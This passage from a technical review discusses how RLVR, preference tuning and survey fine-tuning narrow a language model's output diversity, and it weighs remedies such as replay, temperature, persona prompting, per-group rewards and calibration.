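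d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tested temperature more directly on problems that have several correct solutions. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software checks each answer and rewards correct ones. Their measure of diversity is the probability that two randomly chosen correct responses contain different solutions:

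$$D = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

Here $q_c$ is the share of correct responses that use solution $c$. $D$ is 0.5 if a model splits its correct responses evenly between two solutions, and 0.18 if it splits them 90–10.

They trained two sets of models from Qwen2.5-0.5B, one in the usual way and one with "replay". Replay stores one example of each correct solution that the model finds during training, then trains the model on all the stored solutions equally often. They sampled the usual models at six temperatures from 0.5 to 2, and the table gives their highest score on each task.

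| Task | Usual training, highest diversity at any temperature | Replay, temperature of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring a graph | 0.021 | 0.562 |
| Making a target number from given numbers | 0.016 | 0.485 |
| Choosing steps to solve an equation | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| Choosing ingredients within set limits | 0.004 | 0.330 |

On a fifth task, writing short Python functions, the usual models gave too few correct responses for an estimate. Replay helped very little on the equations, compared with the 0.80 that an even spread over the five known solutions would score.

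As with Arabi and colleagues' method, ordinary reinforcement learning can rarely reinforce an answer that the model almost never produces. In a simplified model with a separate logit for each solution, d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that the average size of the update to solution $b$'s logit is at most

$$2B\,\pi_b(1-\pi_b)$$

where $\pi_b$ is the solution's current probability and $B$ is the largest possible size of the training signal. At a probability of one in a million, the update is at most two millionths of $B$. Replay adds an update of

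$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{k}-\pi_b\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of stored solutions and $\lambda$ is the weight of replay. As $\pi_b$ approaches zero, this update approaches $\lambda/k$ instead of vanishing. But replay can only preserve solutions that the model has found at least once.

These results are strong evidence that adjusting temperature can fail badly after this kind of training. They are weaker evidence about surveys, because the aim here is to keep the model producing every correct solution, regardless of how often people would choose each one. Training a survey model on each stored answer equally often would push it towards a uniform distribution. The experiment also compares two ways of training from the same starting point, so it shows that replay prevents the loss of solutions but not that it can restore solutions already lost.

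Inference-time methods did better on larger commercial models. With reasoning switched off, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's temperature from 0 to 2 increased the average number of different correct solutions in eight responses from 0.67 to 1.15, while the share of correct responses fell from 62.1 to 55.9 percent. But raising Kimi K3's temperature from 1 to 1.5 cut the share of correct responses from 96.6 to 21.3 percent, mostly because responses ran on until they reached the length limit.

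d'Aliberti and colleagues also combined four responses from each of two models. For all 21 pairs of models they tried, this gave more different solutions than the average of eight responses from either model alone. The gain was between 0.12 and 0.27 solutions per problem, which is useful but small.

### A weaker response to context

Persona methods depend on a model changing its answer when the prompt describes a different person. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether training towards one point of view weakens this ability. It used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values.

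The questions cover six pairs of opposing values. For each pair, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, which makes 12 copies. They kept back all the questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing. They then measured three things:

- The default is how often the model favours the side it was trained on when the prompt doesn't mention a point of view.
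- Steerability is the share of questions on which the model follows an instruction to take either side. It has to succeed for both sides.
- Recognition is the share of questions on which the model can say which answer matches a described side, again for both sides.

The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1. In the last column, the researchers continued training the one-sided models, but only on recognition questions.

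| Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Preference tuning had a similar effect to the one-sided training in the table, which imitated chosen answers. After DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, steerability stayed above 80 percent when the KL penalty $\beta$ was 2 but fell below 25 percent when $\beta$ was 0.05, a value within the usual range.

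This is a serious problem for persona ensembles, and temperature can't solve it. Suppose the log-odds in favour of A are 8 when the prompt describes a supporter of A and 6 when it describes an opponent. A temperature of 4 reduces them to 2 and 1.5, so the supporter chooses A 88 percent of the time and the opponent 82 percent.

Subtracting the model's default log-odds could work better. If they are 7 with no persona, this leaves 1 for the supporter and −1 for the opponent, or 73 and 27 percent. The method assumes that people without a stated view would split evenly, which is often wrong, and it needs access to the model's probabilities. Dierking and colleagues didn't test it. Their measure of steerability records only which answer is more likely, so a score near zero doesn't rule out a smaller difference between personas, like the one in this example.

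Their free-text results suggest that some of the ability remains. They asked Llama 3.1 to answer in its own words from the side opposed to its training. A second model rated the answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side. The average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, a much smaller loss than on multiple-choice questions. A survey simulation could therefore collect written answers and sort them into categories without further training.

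On this evidence, recognition training is the more reliable remedy. It restored steerability without removing the default, so a narrow default and a weak response to context are separate problems. The training may have worked partly because its questions use nearly the same wording as the steering instructions. The experiment is also deliberately extreme, since every training example favoured the same side, whereas commercial models learn from a mixture of aims.

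### Rater groups merged into one reward

A reward model usually learns from comparisons that don't say which group each rater belongs to. Suppose 55 percent of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 45 percent prefer B to C and C to A. Their pooled choices are as follows:

- 55 percent prefer A to B.
- 55 percent prefer A to C.
- Everyone prefers B to C.

If the data contain each comparison equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B first, 0.53 above A, and C last, 0.99 below A. B scores highest because it does well on average across comparisons, even though more raters like A best. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a reference model that gives every answer equal probability, the tuned model gives B a probability of more than 99 percent.

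A temperature of 10 turns this into 33 percent for A, 55 percent for B and 12 percent for C, but 55 percent of the raters actually put A first, 45 percent put B first and none put C first. The temperature fully undoes the sharpening, but the scores never contained the groups' shares. Identical raters who each chose inconsistently could have produced the same comparisons, so nobody can work out the groups from the scores alone.

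Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) call this missing information "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning*. If developers record each rater's group, they can fit a separate reward to each group. In the example, the first group's reward would favour A and the second's would favour B. Sampling from the two in proportion to group size would then give the right split.

Dierking and colleagues tested a related case by reversing the preferred answer on 25 percent of the training questions. The reward models still scored the majority's side higher on 83 to 100 percent of new questions. With the weakest KL penalty, the tuned models favoured that side on 93 percent of questions, about the same as when the training labels all agreed. But each question still had only one label, so the test simulates disagreement across questions rather than between raters on the same question.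 Most of these tuned models also put less than 40 percent of their probability on the two answer letters, which makes the percentages less reliable.

If the model learned in pretraining what each group thinks, prompting it with a persona for each group and weighting the answers by group size could recover the groups' differing views without relying on the merged reward. This works only if the model still responds to the persona descriptions after tuning.

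The evidence for that is mixed. Dierking and colleagues took 719 political questions from Pew surveys on which more than 65 percent of very liberal Democrats gave one answer and more than 65 percent of very conservative Republicans gave the opposite one. Before any one-sided training, the model matched both groups to their answers on only 13 percent of the test questions. Random guessing would succeed on about 25 percent, so the model must often have picked the same answer for both groups. When told to answer as each group, it got both right on 46 percent.

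The difference between 13 and 46 percent shows that the wording of the task matters a great deal. The model had probably already had some tuning, since it followed instructions well on the cultural questions, so we can't infer from the low scores what it had learned from pretraining alone. Recognition training after the one-sided training raised the 13 percent figure to 64 percent on new questions, so a moderate amount of labelled data can make up for much of what the model lacks or cannot access. Bang and colleagues' simulated partisans had a different problem. They leaned in the right direction for each party but exaggerated the gap between the parties.

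Another remedy is to set the shares separately from the reward. Dierking and colleagues add a penalty to the usual objective for moving away from a target distribution over points of view. For point of view $s$, the best distribution under their objective is

$$p(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-a}\, q(s)^{a}$$

where $p_{\text{RLHF}}$ is the distribution that ordinary tuning would produce, $q$ is the target and $a$ is between 0 and 1. In the running example, ordinary tuning gives A 96 percent and the target is 40 percent. With $a$ at 0.9, the result is about 49 percent. The method moved the answers closer to the target in both of the settings in which the researchers tried it, which is only preliminary evidence.

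They also prove that the best solution changes only how often each point of view appears, not the mix of responses within it. Software could therefore get the same result without training by choosing a point of view according to the target shares, then sampling until a response expresses it. That would take about 25 attempts for a view with a probability of 4 percent, but about a million for a one-in-a-million view. In the second case, training would be the only practical option of the two.

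### When does restoring calibration cost accuracy?

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar question for factual tests, where calibration means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The paper defines a threshold as the highest accuracy a model could reach while staying perfectly calibrated.

A model whose accuracy is below the threshold is in the "calibratable regime", where it can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. For example, if the threshold is 60 percent, some model with 50 percent accuracy has no calibration error. A model above the threshold is in the "non-calibratable regime", where some calibration error is unavoidable unless the model gives up accuracy.

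Xiao and colleagues find that preference-tuned models are usually below the threshold. Fine-tuning on questions from the relevant subject reduced the models' calibration error from 14–20 percent to 2–7 percent. Training harder for accuracy can push a model above the threshold, so Xiao and colleagues add a penalty for calibration error to limit the harm to calibration. Developers can't look up a fixed value for the threshold because it depends on what current models and training methods can achieve.

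The useful idea for surveys is that a model can be overconfident without lacking knowledge, and such a model can be calibrated without losing performance. The rest carries over poorly, because even uniform answers can have zero calibration error, while a survey simulation has to match the shares on each question. Being below Xiao and colleagues' threshold is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can simulate a survey.

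This kind of conflict also does not arise when a model matches the survey target exactly. If the model reproduces the population's share for each answer on every question, it is calibrated to the population, and its top answer is the best guess for a randomly chosen person.

### What does survey training cost?

In Jo's tests, fine-tuning had hard-to-predict effects on unrelated tasks. Training on OpinionQA made the model less accurate and less confident on most of the 15 MMLU subjects that Jo shows, while training on *Family Feud* made it more accurate and more confident. Jo suggests that learning to spread probability over answer letters interfered with the model's answers on other multiple-choice tests, but didn't test this explanation.

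To look for changes in ordinary conversation, Jo also sampled 100 responses to each of eight simple requests. The OpinionQA model showed no obvious change. The *Family Feud* model had learned to end its answers quickly. It consistently told only the first half of a joke, such as "Why did the scarecrow win an award?", and cut off about a third of its stories early. Because these unfinished jokes were more varied than the original model's jokes, a measure of diversity alone would have counted the change as an improvement.

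Removable LoRA weights would confine these side effects to survey work, and reinforcement learning like Arabi and colleagues' might reduce them.

The shortage of survey data is harder to avoid. OpinionQA was too small for Jo's comparison of topics, so Jo collected more questions from Pew. Most new questions will have no close match in the training data, and for those, training may teach a model little more than how confident to be.

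Opinions also change after a survey ends. Jo compared topics using mainly surveys from 2016 to 2019, to limit the effect of changes over time. If support for a policy has since risen from 40 to 55 percent, a model that perfectly reproduces the old survey is wrong by 15 points. Fitted temperatures, regressions and group weights go out of date too, but a researcher with new survey results can refit them in minutes, while a trained model needs another training run and new checks for side effects.
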